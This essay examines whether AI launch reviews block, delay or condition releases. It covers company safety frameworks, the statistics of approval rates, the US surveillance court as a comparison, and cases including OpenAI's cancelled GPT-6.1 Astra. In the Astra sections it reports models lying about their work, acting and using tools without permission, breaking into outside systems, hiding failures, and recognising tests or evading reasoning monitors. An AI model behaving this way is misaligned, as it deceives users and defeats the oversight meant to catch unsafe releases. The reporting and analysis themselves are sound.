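# Do AI launch reviews ever block, delay or condition a release? The evidence

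## What is an AI launch review, and what counts as an effect?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, test a new model for dangerous abilities before they offer it to customers. In the launch review, a person, committee or board (the review body) then judges whether the company may release the model, and on what terms.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026), and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Each document sets out what the company will test for and what it will do if the results are bad. The companies wrote these rules for themselves and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in 2026 and OpenAI began to do. The law now covers part of this too. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets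 California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### From finished training to release

A launch normally goes through tests, a comparison of the results with thresholds, a written recommendation, a decision and a public report. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI published more than usual during the process.

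The rules for Astra came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025). OpenAI first runs automated tests. Before each test, it sets a score that would suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, since refusals would hide what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research) and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while one at the Critical threshold opens a new route. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

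On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. The model had a perfect score on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the training data had revealed the answers. In further testing, its staff therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. They also had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

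Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment. OpenAI treats test scores as one input to a "holistic judgment". Anthropic decided in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted in the same notice that ruling this out was getting harder and rested on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Reviewers therefore have a real decision to make, and a company that is eager to launch can interpret unclear evidence in favor of release.

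At OpenAI, staff put the test results in a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as attacks by human experts or studies by outside evaluators. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose further safeguards or different terms of release.

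None of the three is a flat recommendation against release. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Under its legal framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that bring the risk down. The framework states this as a rule for the company and does not give the reviewers the power to refuse a release.

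A review changes a release, if at all, at the recommendation or at the decision that follows it. The developer then publishes a system card, which reports the model's safety tests and the grounds for releasing it. For Astra, OpenAI published the full card on release day with a summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI (2026) added notes to the card on 22 and 29 September. Outsiders could read a good deal about the tests, but OpenAI did not disclose in the 1 September post or the release-day summary what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended or who had made the decision.

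### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership decides whether to release and accepts any remaining risk. It also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the last word when the group disagrees. Leadership may go ahead before the group has finished, and the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors oversees leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course. The section on boards and governments covers how far the board has used these powers.

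The staffing of this arrangement is in dispute. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that the team remains.

Under the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, together made the final judgment on a model's abilities and safeguards. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect members of the board and have no financial stake in the company, sit above them. The 2026 versions of the policy gave the Trust more to do. According to Anthropic, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk assessments since April, and it must approve the company's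 choice of outside reviewers.

Those powers allow inspection but cannot stop a launch. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the power that comes closest to a veto. The board and the Trust must both approve if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, the argument that its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

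Google DeepMind and Microsoft each published a framework in February 2025 that kept the release decision inside the company. Google DeepMind assigned the decision to corporate governance bodies, giving several internal councils as examples, including one for the safety of highly capable AI. If a model reached one of the framework's thresholds, such a body had to accept a written safety case before general release. At Microsoft, staff sent a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, who made the final decision.

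### What changed in 2026

An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compared the first three policies and found that all of them set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards were not good enough. This made the early policies fairly easy to check from outside, because an observer could ask whether a model had met the condition and, if it had, whether the company had stopped.

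Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities and could not make them safe. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to do so unilaterally. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* also notes this change. A clarification in April added that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks fit, a permission it would have had anyway.

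In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and Risk Reports that estimate the combined risk from all its deployed models. The reports contain more reasoning than a system card. GovAI points out that they cover the company's grounds for continuing to develop and deploy, and that Anthropic can use them to declare the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high while still proceeding. Anyone studying whether reviews have an effect therefore has more to read, but a finding of high risk no longer implies a particular decision. The newest version, 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and keeps the roadmap, the reports and the outside review.

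Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI would respond to a model with Critical capability by halting further development until it had specified safeguards for that level. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it had not done so by 7 August, when it said that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal activities that did not yet meet its new security controls, but not all work on the model. Whether this was the promised halt depends on whether the new controls were the safeguards the framework required, and OpenAI made that judgment itself.

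Eleven days later the company said that it was rewriting the framework, and Astra was not the only reason. Another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the changes as a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the break-in. As the main addition, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would extend the framework to bring safeguards together across training as well as deployment. By 28 September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns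 from rewards, but it was still working on a framework to codify this. Astra had by then been on sale for more than three weeks, and OpenAI had justified its release under the existing framework.

### The possible outcomes

A launch review can end in five ways.

- Approval unchanged: the company releases what it submitted, on the terms it proposed.
- Conditional approval: the company may release only if it makes stated changes, adds safeguards or limits who gets access.
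- Delay: the company puts the release off until it has done more testing or repair.
- Refusal: the company decides that it will not release a finished model or product.
- Withdrawal: the people who proposed the launch take it back before anyone decides.

A review can affect the same launch in more than one way. For example, a review body may delay a model for a month and then approve it on the condition that only a small group of customers gets access.

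Withdrawals are the hardest effect to detect because they leave no decision behind. They may also account for much of a review body's influence. A product team that expects an objection may fix its proposal before submitting it, or drop it. This is called anticipatory compliance, and the minutes don't show it, because the review body either approves the fixed proposal unchanged or never receives one.

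### What counts as an effect

A review matters if it has a counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what the company released and what it would have released without the review. The outcome alone therefore does not show whether a review mattered. Rubber-stamping means approving whatever is submitted, so the outcome is the same as it would be without a review. Reviewers who deliberate instead weigh a submission on its merits, so a bad enough one would be changed or blocked.

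The two definitions describe how a body would treat a bad proposal, so they are hard to apply to a record of actual proposals. A careful committee that has received only sound proposals may never have changed anything. Conversely, a company rule that imposes a two-week wait on every launch changes every release date without any deliberation.

The effect also depends on what "without the review" means. Cancelling a single meeting after engineers have spent months preparing for it might change nothing. If the company abolished the review altogether, engineers would know that nobody was going to check, and they might build something else. Only the second comparison includes anticipatory compliance. A company that wants to defend its review body will naturally prefer that comparison, and may be right to, but the effect is then much harder to prove.

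Delays are easy to attribute to a review that did not cause them. In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a model on 1 April. On 25 March its review body asks for further tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks. The review body approves the model on 15 April after the tests are finished, and the company releases it on 20 April. The company announces that it took 19 extra days to get safety right, but the servers needed to run the model were not ready until 20 April. The review did not delay the release, because the model would have come out on the same day without it.

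If the servers had been ready on 5 April, the company could have launched that day but would have waited until the 15th for approval, so the review would account for ten days of the fourteen-day delay. If the servers were late, as in the first version, but the extra tests exposed a flaw that the engineers then repaired, the review would still not have changed the launch date, but customers would have received a safer model. In the first version, we also don't know whether the review body would have insisted on more tests if the delay had hurt the company, because the company was waiting for servers anyway.

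Commercial reasons for waiting include server capacity, a rival's launch date and the cost of running the model. Technical reasons include a model that is too slow or fails at ordinary work. Legal reasons include an unfinished filing or a government's request. Several reasons usually apply at once. When OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite public positions on pausing in August 2026, both were preparing to go public and faced a voluntary federal review whose details were undisclosed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

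The safety rules allow for some of these other reasons. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully and stays more protective than the competitor. A reviewer who applies that clause makes a safety judgment that depends on the market. When motives are mixed, the test is the same as for the invented launch, namely whether the company would still have waited without the safety finding if everything else had been the same.

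A decision to pause training is also different from a decision about release. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, and put its largest planned run on hold. The first pause could delay a launch. The second pause affected later versions of Astra, and OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, so it is not evidence that anyone held back the version that went on sale six days later. A company can also refuse to release a model but continue training it or using it in-house, where it may do a great deal of work.

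## What can an approval rate show?

Outsiders judging a review body often have only its approval rate, the share of submissions it approves with or without conditions. A rate near 100% is weak evidence for a critic who alleges rubber-stamping, because a careful body could have the same rate as a useless one. One refusal is also a poor guide to how the body treats everything else, so the company makes a weak defense if it only points to a launch the body once turned down.

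### Short records

An AI developer may review only a handful of major models a year, so its record of reviews is short. Surgeons have the same difficulty when a new operation has gone well every time so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends they use a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n cases, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3/n.

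The rule follows from supposing that a body refuses each submission with probability p and that its decisions are independent. The chance of no refusals in n reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For 20 reviews the exact bound is about 14%, and the shortcut gives 15%. A body that has approved 20 launches out of 20 might therefore refuse one in seven in the long run. After five approvals with no refusals the bound is 45%, and after a hundred it is 3%. If several of the submissions were versions of the same model, the decisions were not independent, and the record is even weaker evidence of how often the body refuses.

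The bound is a worst case, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends starting from everything already known about the case. For a review body, that includes its rules. If the rules give a committee no power to refuse, they are enough to explain why it has never refused.

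If a strict review body refuses 5% of submissions and a lenient one refuses 0.5%, the strict body has a 36% chance of completing 20 reviews without a refusal (0.95²⁰), and the lenient body has a 90% chance (0.995²⁰). Twenty straight approvals are therefore about 2.5 times as likely from the lenient body. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should end up about 72% sure that the body is lenient. Reaching odds of ten to one would take about 50 approvals in a row, which could mean many years of major launches.

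A refusal shifts the odds further. The strict body has a 64% chance of refusing at least once in 20 reviews, and the lenient body just under 10%. At least one refusal therefore favors the strict body by about 6.7 to 1. If the observer knows there was exactly one refusal, the odds are closer to 4 to 1.

That is fair evidence of how often a body refuses, but rigor also depends on what it refuses. A committee that refused a harmless product and approved a dangerous one would still have a refusal on record. The odds also assume that the observer has seen all 20 decisions. A lenient body that has handled 400 submissions has an 87% chance of having refused at least one, and if the company publicizes only that refusal, the body will look strict.

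### Repairs made before the review

Anticipatory compliance can make even a long and complete record misleading. Suppose a company plans 100 launches, 30 of them unsafe, and would release all 100 if it had no review. Because the teams expect a review, they repair 24 of the unsafe products and drop 3. They submit the other 97: 70 that were always safe, 24 repaired and 3 still unsafe. The board refuses two of the unsafe products and mistakenly approves the third. Its approval rate is 98% (95 of 97), even though the review has reduced unsafe launches from 30 to 1.

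The review prevented 29 unsafe launches, but the board's minutes contain only two refusals. The other 27 never reached a vote in unsafe form because the teams had already dealt with the problems, which they would not have done if they had expected the board to approve anything.

A second company also plans 100 launches, 30 of them unsafe. Its teams know the board does whatever management wants, so they fix nothing. They drop three safe products for lack of customers and submit the other 97. Management has already cancelled two of these, both safe, because they cost too much to run, and the board closes their files by recording them as refused. It approves the other 95, including all 30 unsafe products. This board has changed nothing, but it has the same 98% approval rate and the same number of refusals as the first company's board.

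The first company's result assumes that no team would have made repairs without the review, and a real company would have to defend that assumption. Perhaps engineers would have fixed 20 of the 24 products anyway, for fear of lawsuits or bad press. Then 10 unsafe products would have launched without a review, not 30, and the board would deserve credit for preventing 9 unsafe launches. Its approval rate would still be 98%. To claim credit for preventing 29, the company would need evidence from before the vote.

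### What goes into the count

The first company could also truthfully publish quite different figures. It released 95 of the 97 products its teams submitted (98%), and 95 of the 100 they planned. Only 71 of the 100 went out as first planned (the 70 safe ones and the one the board missed). If the company also counted 300 routine updates, all approved, its approval rate would rise to 99.5%, although the board would have treated the risky launches the same way.

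Repeat submissions cause a similar problem. Imagine a board that approves six of ten products at the first attempt, refuses four, and approves those four when they come back. Its approval rate is 100% if we count products, 71% (10 of 14) if we count submissions, and 60% if we count only first attempts. A board that wants to look strict would prefer the 60% figure, but that figure is meaningful only if the four teams improved their products before resubmitting. If they resubmitted the same products and the board gave way, the refusals only delayed them.

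Conditions can also make a review look more effective than it is. A board that attaches "report back in six months" to every approval has a conditional approval rate of 100% but may never have changed a product. Another board might attach conditions to only one launch in ten but require the team to remove a dangerous feature each time. The second board does more for safety, but it would rank far below the first in a table of conditional approvals.

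### The US surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a useful case because outsiders have argued for years over its approval rate and the US government now publishes two sets of figures for it. Congress set up the court in 1978 to rule on federal agencies' requests for warrants to gather intelligence. Its judges work in secret and normally hear only from the government. Clarke reports in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* that agencies made 33,900 such requests between 1979 and 2012 and that the judges denied eleven, an approval rate of 99.97%. With so many requests, chance has little effect on the rate, yet people still disagreed about what it meant.

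The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, gave his explanation in two letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July and October 2013. According to Walton (2013), the government usually submits a proposed application at least seven days before it wants the court to consider the matter. A lawyer on the court's staff checks it, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge, including any weaknesses. The staff lawyer then tells the government the judge's preliminary view. The government can add information, change its request, ask for a hearing, file without changes or give up. The approval rate of over 99% covered only the final applications on which the court acted, so it didn't show what the government had changed or abandoned before then.

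The court began to count those changes. Walton found that, from July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters, excluding typographical corrections. The changes were to either the information the government provided or the powers the court granted. *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"* (Lin, 2015) counts only what the court did to the requests it received, and reports 34 modifications and no denials among 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance in 2013, or about 2%.

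Walton warned that his figure was imprecise. It was based on informal conversations, and he wrote that it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

A 2015 law, the USA Freedom Act, then required the federal courts to publish yearly statistics. These include proposed applications that the government dropped after learning that the court would not grant them. The courts' count still differs widely from the Justice Department's count of final applications. For 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports that the court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance and modified the proposed orders in eight. The same report gives the courts' count, in which the court received 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright. For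 2018, the department reported one full denial on its own count and 27 on the courts' count.

The table gives the courts' count for surveillance and physical searches in three years. The 2024 figures come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts and leave out one application still pending at the end of the year.

| Year | Applications | Granted without substantive changes to the order | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
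|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,142 | 830 (73%) | 245 (21%) | 40 (4%) | 27 (2%) |
| 2024 | 307 | 228 (74%) | 64 (21%) | 15 (5%) | 0 |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 (61%) | 82 (32%) | 15 (6%) | 3 (1%) |

The number of applications fell by more than three quarters between 2018 and 2025. Agencies may have stopped bringing weak requests, which would be anticipatory compliance, or they may have had fewer people to watch, but the table cannot show which.

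A change in reporting method can also look like a change in behavior. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 26 full denials among 1,614 applications in 2017, more than twice Clarke's figure for the court's first 33 years. Commentators called this a record, but FPRI's *The 2017 FISA Reporting Season Has Ended* (2018) points out that the relatively new reporting requirement had covered only two full years, 2016 and 2017.

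The Administrative Office counts shortening a warrant or adding a reporting requirement as a substantive modification, so some of the 82 changes in 2025 may have left the surveillance itself much as the government proposed it. The office does not count facts the government adds to its application in response to the court's questions, unless the proposed order changes as well. Walton's 24.4% did include changes to the information, so it and the later percentages measure different things and should not be read as a trend.

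### Two readings of the same figures

Defenders of the court read the changes as proof that the judges deliberate. Brenner (2013), in *The Data on FISA Warrants*, took Walton's letter to mean that the court "bounces a quarter" of applications. According to MLex (2026), James Boasberg, who served on the court from 2014 to 2021 and became its presiding judge, denied in March 2026 that it was a rubber stamp and said that about 20% of applications had to be modified before approval. He said judges ask, for example, how the government knows that the target, and not his wife, uses a particular computer. The court does sometimes refuse outright. In a January 2025 opinion released by the office of the US director of national intelligence (ODNI, 2025), it rejected a surveillance technique because the proposed use did not meet the law's requirements.

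Skeptics can use the same documents. Texas Public Radio (2013) noted that Walton's letter also exposed the court to the charge of working "hand in glove" with government lawyers, since its staff might meet them two or three times a week. When a court helps an applicant fix its paperwork, it may be improving the request or only making it approvable. Lin thinks neither side's story is entirely true. He notes that critics can still point to the 76% of applications that went through unchanged, but adds that this is far below 99%.

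I find it hard to get from either percentage to the counterfactual effect.

An application can change substantially without affecting whom the agency watches, how it watches them or for how long. An application that was approved unchanged may have been sound because the lawyers who drafted it knew what the judge would ask.

Clarke builds his argument on that second possibility. Requests take time and put the government's reputation at risk. Its lawyers have filed so many that they can predict the answer, helped by early signals from the judges, so they have little reason to file a request that will fail. If the court became stricter, they would file fewer or better requests, and the approval rate would hardly change. Clarke concludes that the rate alone is not meaningful evidence of neglect.

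Clarke's evidence is that other one-sided proceedings have similar approval rates. Courts approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for wiretaps in criminal cases between 1968 and 2012. In one year, they also approved 760 of 763 requests for search warrants with delayed notice. Clarke accepts as credible the objection that those courts may be rubber stamps too. Criminal wiretaps also usually face a later check that intelligence warrants lack, because a defendant can ask the trial judge to exclude the evidence.

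The argument applies only partly to AI launches. A team at an AI developer has far fewer past decisions to learn from than the government's lawyers, and a standard such as OpenAI's "holistic judgment" is harder to predict than a familiar legal test. Such teams would probably sometimes misjudge what reviewers will approve. A long run of approvals would then need another explanation, such as informal advice from the reviewers before formal submission, or reviewers who do not object.

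Clarke would rather critics looked at the substance of what the court approves. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General did something close to this when it audited 29 approved applications from fiscal years 2015 to 2019. The FBI is supposed to keep a file of documents supporting each factual statement in an application. After the auditors' first findings, the Justice Department told the court of 209 errors in the 29 applications and said it considered four of the errors material. The auditors also found that the supporting file was missing or incomplete for 183 of the more than 7,000 applications the court had authorized.

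According to a reply in Lawfare, most of the mistakes were technical and none had affected a ruling. That is a reasonable defense of the outcomes, but it does little to show the court would have caught a serious error. The judges relied on the government's account of the facts, and even a judge who reads closely may not notice that a supporting document is missing from an FBI file. Reviewers at an AI company who depend on its staff's own test reports have the same weakness, however often they ask for changes.

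## Has a developer refused to release a finished model?

AI developers publish no yearly count of refusals like the one for the surveillance court, so the evidence is individual cases. The two main ones are Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model in 2022 and OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Both companies had a working model they could have offered to customers. Only OpenAI said that its model had done badly on safety tests, and it released a successor seven weeks later.

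Some other well-known episodes were not refusals to release a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview, and the adult mode OpenAI planned for ChatGPT was a feature rather than a model.

### Anthropic's early Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic wrote that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of offering it to the public. By early 2023, a few partner companies, including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, were testing Claude privately. Anthropic opened it to other customers on 14 March.

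Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since given more weight to a different reason. In February 2026 he told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He said that once another company had launched a chatbot, the race had started and Anthropic could release its own. NDTV quotes him as saying that the wait probably gave the world a few extra months and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. He had described the same fear to TIME in 2024, saying he suspected that waiting was right but did not think it was clear-cut.

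The two reasons fit together fairly well. The 2023 essay adds that Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed, and a model that is only slightly ahead gives rivals less reason to hurry. But both accounts came after ChatGPT's success, when it was clear what Anthropic had given up. In mid-2022 Anthropic was a research company little more than a year old, with no product. Holding back a chatbot probably seemed a smaller sacrifice then than it does in hindsight.

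Amodei was worried about what competitors would do after seeing Claude, which also differs from finding the model unsafe. Better results on safety tests would not have eased that worry, and a more capable Claude would have increased it, even if the model had been harmless. On Amodei's account, another company's launch made the release acceptable. Anthropic had not been waiting for its engineers to fix anything.

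Anthropic had no formal policy for reviewing launches at the time. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy came out six months after Claude went on sale. The case is good evidence that a company's leaders can hold back a finished model and lose business as a result, but it is poor evidence about launch reviews, because the leaders wanted to wait and nobody had to stop them.

Critics also doubt that holding Claude back slowed the race. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023) that rumors of an Anthropic chatbot spread through OpenAI in the fall of 2022, shortly before OpenAI's leaders decided to release ChatGPT. If the rumors hastened that decision, Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI without releasing anything.

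That is mainly an objection to training the model. Once Claude existed, a public launch in the summer of 2022 would surely have put more pressure on OpenAI than a rumor did. Amodei's "few months" is therefore plausible, but it can't be checked, because nobody knows when OpenAI would have launched ChatGPT if its staff had never heard of Claude.

Anthropic eventually released Claude, so what looked like a refusal at the time turned out to be a delay of most of a year.

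### OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns during internal testing, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and to Codex, its coding product, in October 2026. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

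Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two areas. The first was deception. The model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. A coding agent with this fault might report running tests that it had skipped. The second was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

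The second fault is closely related to what made the model attractive. Jain said in a statement that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. An agent that keeps looking for ways around obstacles finishes more work, but the user would have forbidden some of the ways it finds.

The OpenAI case is much better evidence of a review at work than the Claude case. OpenAI intended to launch within days or weeks, so it would probably have released the model if the tests had gone well. The reasons for holding the model back concerned the model itself and came from people whose job was to test it.

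It is less clear how much the formal review contributed. Jain's explanation does not establish whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the cancellation or OpenAI's leaders decided after hearing from the researchers. The company's Preparedness Framework sets no thresholds for deception or acting without permission, although either could weaken the safeguards for a model that has crossed one of its other thresholds. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a broader standard than the published thresholds, but outsiders do not know what that standard is.

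### Was the model scrapped or delayed?

News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the release or delayed it. Zeff wrote that the company was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models instead. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cited a New York Times report to the same effect. Beaumont (2026), writing for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described a delay, and Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, also expected one.

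OpenAI's later releases settle most of this. The October and November dates below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and from *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which describes tests of the next flagship model by SecureBio, a biosecurity group.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
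| 21–27 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and pauses some training of its most advanced models |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI will not launch GPT-6.1 Astra as planned |
| 7 October | OpenAI publishes safety results for an update to Sol and Luna |
| 26 October | OpenAI publishes safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra; SecureBio gets early access to GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

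OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra without releasing the version between them. "Scrapped" is therefore the better word for that version, and the decision counts as a refusal under the definition used here.

For customers, the refusal was closer to a delay. They had expected a better Astra in October and got one on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks later, depending on which day in October OpenAI had in mind. If OpenAI had always planned to release GPT-6.2 in mid-November, customers lost only a few weeks' use of an intermediate version, and nothing else was delayed.

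The two models may also share a base model, which is the network before the later stages of training that shape its behavior. According to Davis (2026), who summarized the Journal's article, OpenAI said it would investigate the failures and use the same base model for further research. The refusal was final if OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra separately, but if Astra came from that base, OpenAI in effect reworked the model it had refused to release and then released it under a new number.

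A developer gives up less by refusing to release a model when its replacement is almost ready. OpenAI released two flagship models within 75 days that autumn. A company that releases one flagship a year would give up far more by cancelling it, so OpenAI's willingness to drop GPT-6.1 is weak evidence that it would drop a model it could not soon replace.

### The same faults in the next model

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported a problem much like one of the two that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "blocker deception". According to Mowshowitz's summary of the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model's behavior matches what people want from it), especially when working as agents. But they were more likely to leave out known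 obstacles when they reported on their work.

*What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report by The New Stack that, in OpenAI's tests, the new Astra concealed failures in its coding work twice as often. Owen points out that the headline does not name the model OpenAI compared it with. A doubling matters much more if the earlier rate was 20% than if it was 1%.

OpenAI refused one model that was less honest with users than its predecessor, and seven weeks later approved another that was less open about its failures. GPT-6.1's dishonesty may have been much worse. Its tendency to act without permission may also have been the deciding factor, and the new model's results in agent work suggest that OpenAI had reduced this tendency to roughly the level of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also described the new models' safeguards as its strongest yet, so it may have accepted a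 flaw in the model because other protections had improved. Or it may have lowered its standard because it did not want to cancel two flagship models in a row.

We would need both models' scores on the same tests to choose between these explanations. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, notes that the Journal did not say which two evaluations the model had done worse on. Until OpenAI publishes the results, it is reasonable to say that the company refused to release GPT-6.1, but not that it has a rule against releasing any model that is less honest than its predecessor.

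Mowshowitz is also skeptical of the reassuring part of the card. He thought GPT-6 Astra was already badly aligned, so he takes little comfort in the new model matching it. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test can score better without being safer. Reviewers who compare a new model's scores with an old one's may then approve a model they would have refused if they had seen how it behaves in ordinary use.

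The checks on GPT-6.2 Astra led to at least one fix. SecureBio tested an early version with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off and found that the model itself rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all of them. The practical benefit was probably modest, because versions with full production safeguards had already been refusing these requests, but the fix provided a backup in case the filters failed.

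### The timing of the cancellation

The news about GPT-6.1 Astra came at a time when looking careful would help OpenAI. The next day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to open its developer conference in San Francisco, and its president, Greg Brockman, was expected at a White House meeting of AI executives with President Trump. Beaumont notes that technology companies were under new pressure to answer for misuse of their models.

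OpenAI had its own reasons to worry about agents that exceed their instructions. Kanchwala writes that, besides the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI model had accessed a database of Australia's health system. In the week before the cancellation, OpenAI said it would pause training its top models on tasks that involve external tools. It would have been hard to explain releasing, a few days later, a model that used such tools without permission.

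A cynic could conclude that OpenAI gave up a minor upgrade for good publicity. The conference may also be a more ordinary reason for the date. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, thought OpenAI might have announced the model there. If so, the company had to decide by 29 September regardless of events in Washington.

OpenAI's other releases count against the publicity theory, because a company that mainly wanted to look cautious could have held back everything for a while. OpenAI canceled only the model in which its researchers had found faults. It released Sol and Luna the week before, updated them nine days after the cancellation, and published results for GPT-6.1 Terra later in October.

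The political pressure may still have made OpenAI stricter than it would have been in a quieter month. Even if it did, the researchers' findings would still have changed what OpenAI released, because without them the company would have had no reason to drop this particular model. But in that case, the same findings might not stop a launch when fewer people were watching.

### Smaller cases

Meta announced a delay in 2023 that turned into a refusal. In July of that year it released Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download. It had trained models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but it held back the 34-billion model. In a footnote to its Llama 2 paper, Meta explained that it was delaying the release because it had lacked time for enough red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

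Meta never released the 34-billion-parameter chat model. But in August 2023 it released Code Llama, a set of programming models built on Llama 2, including one with 34 billion parameters. Safety concerns had evidently not ruled out every model of that size.

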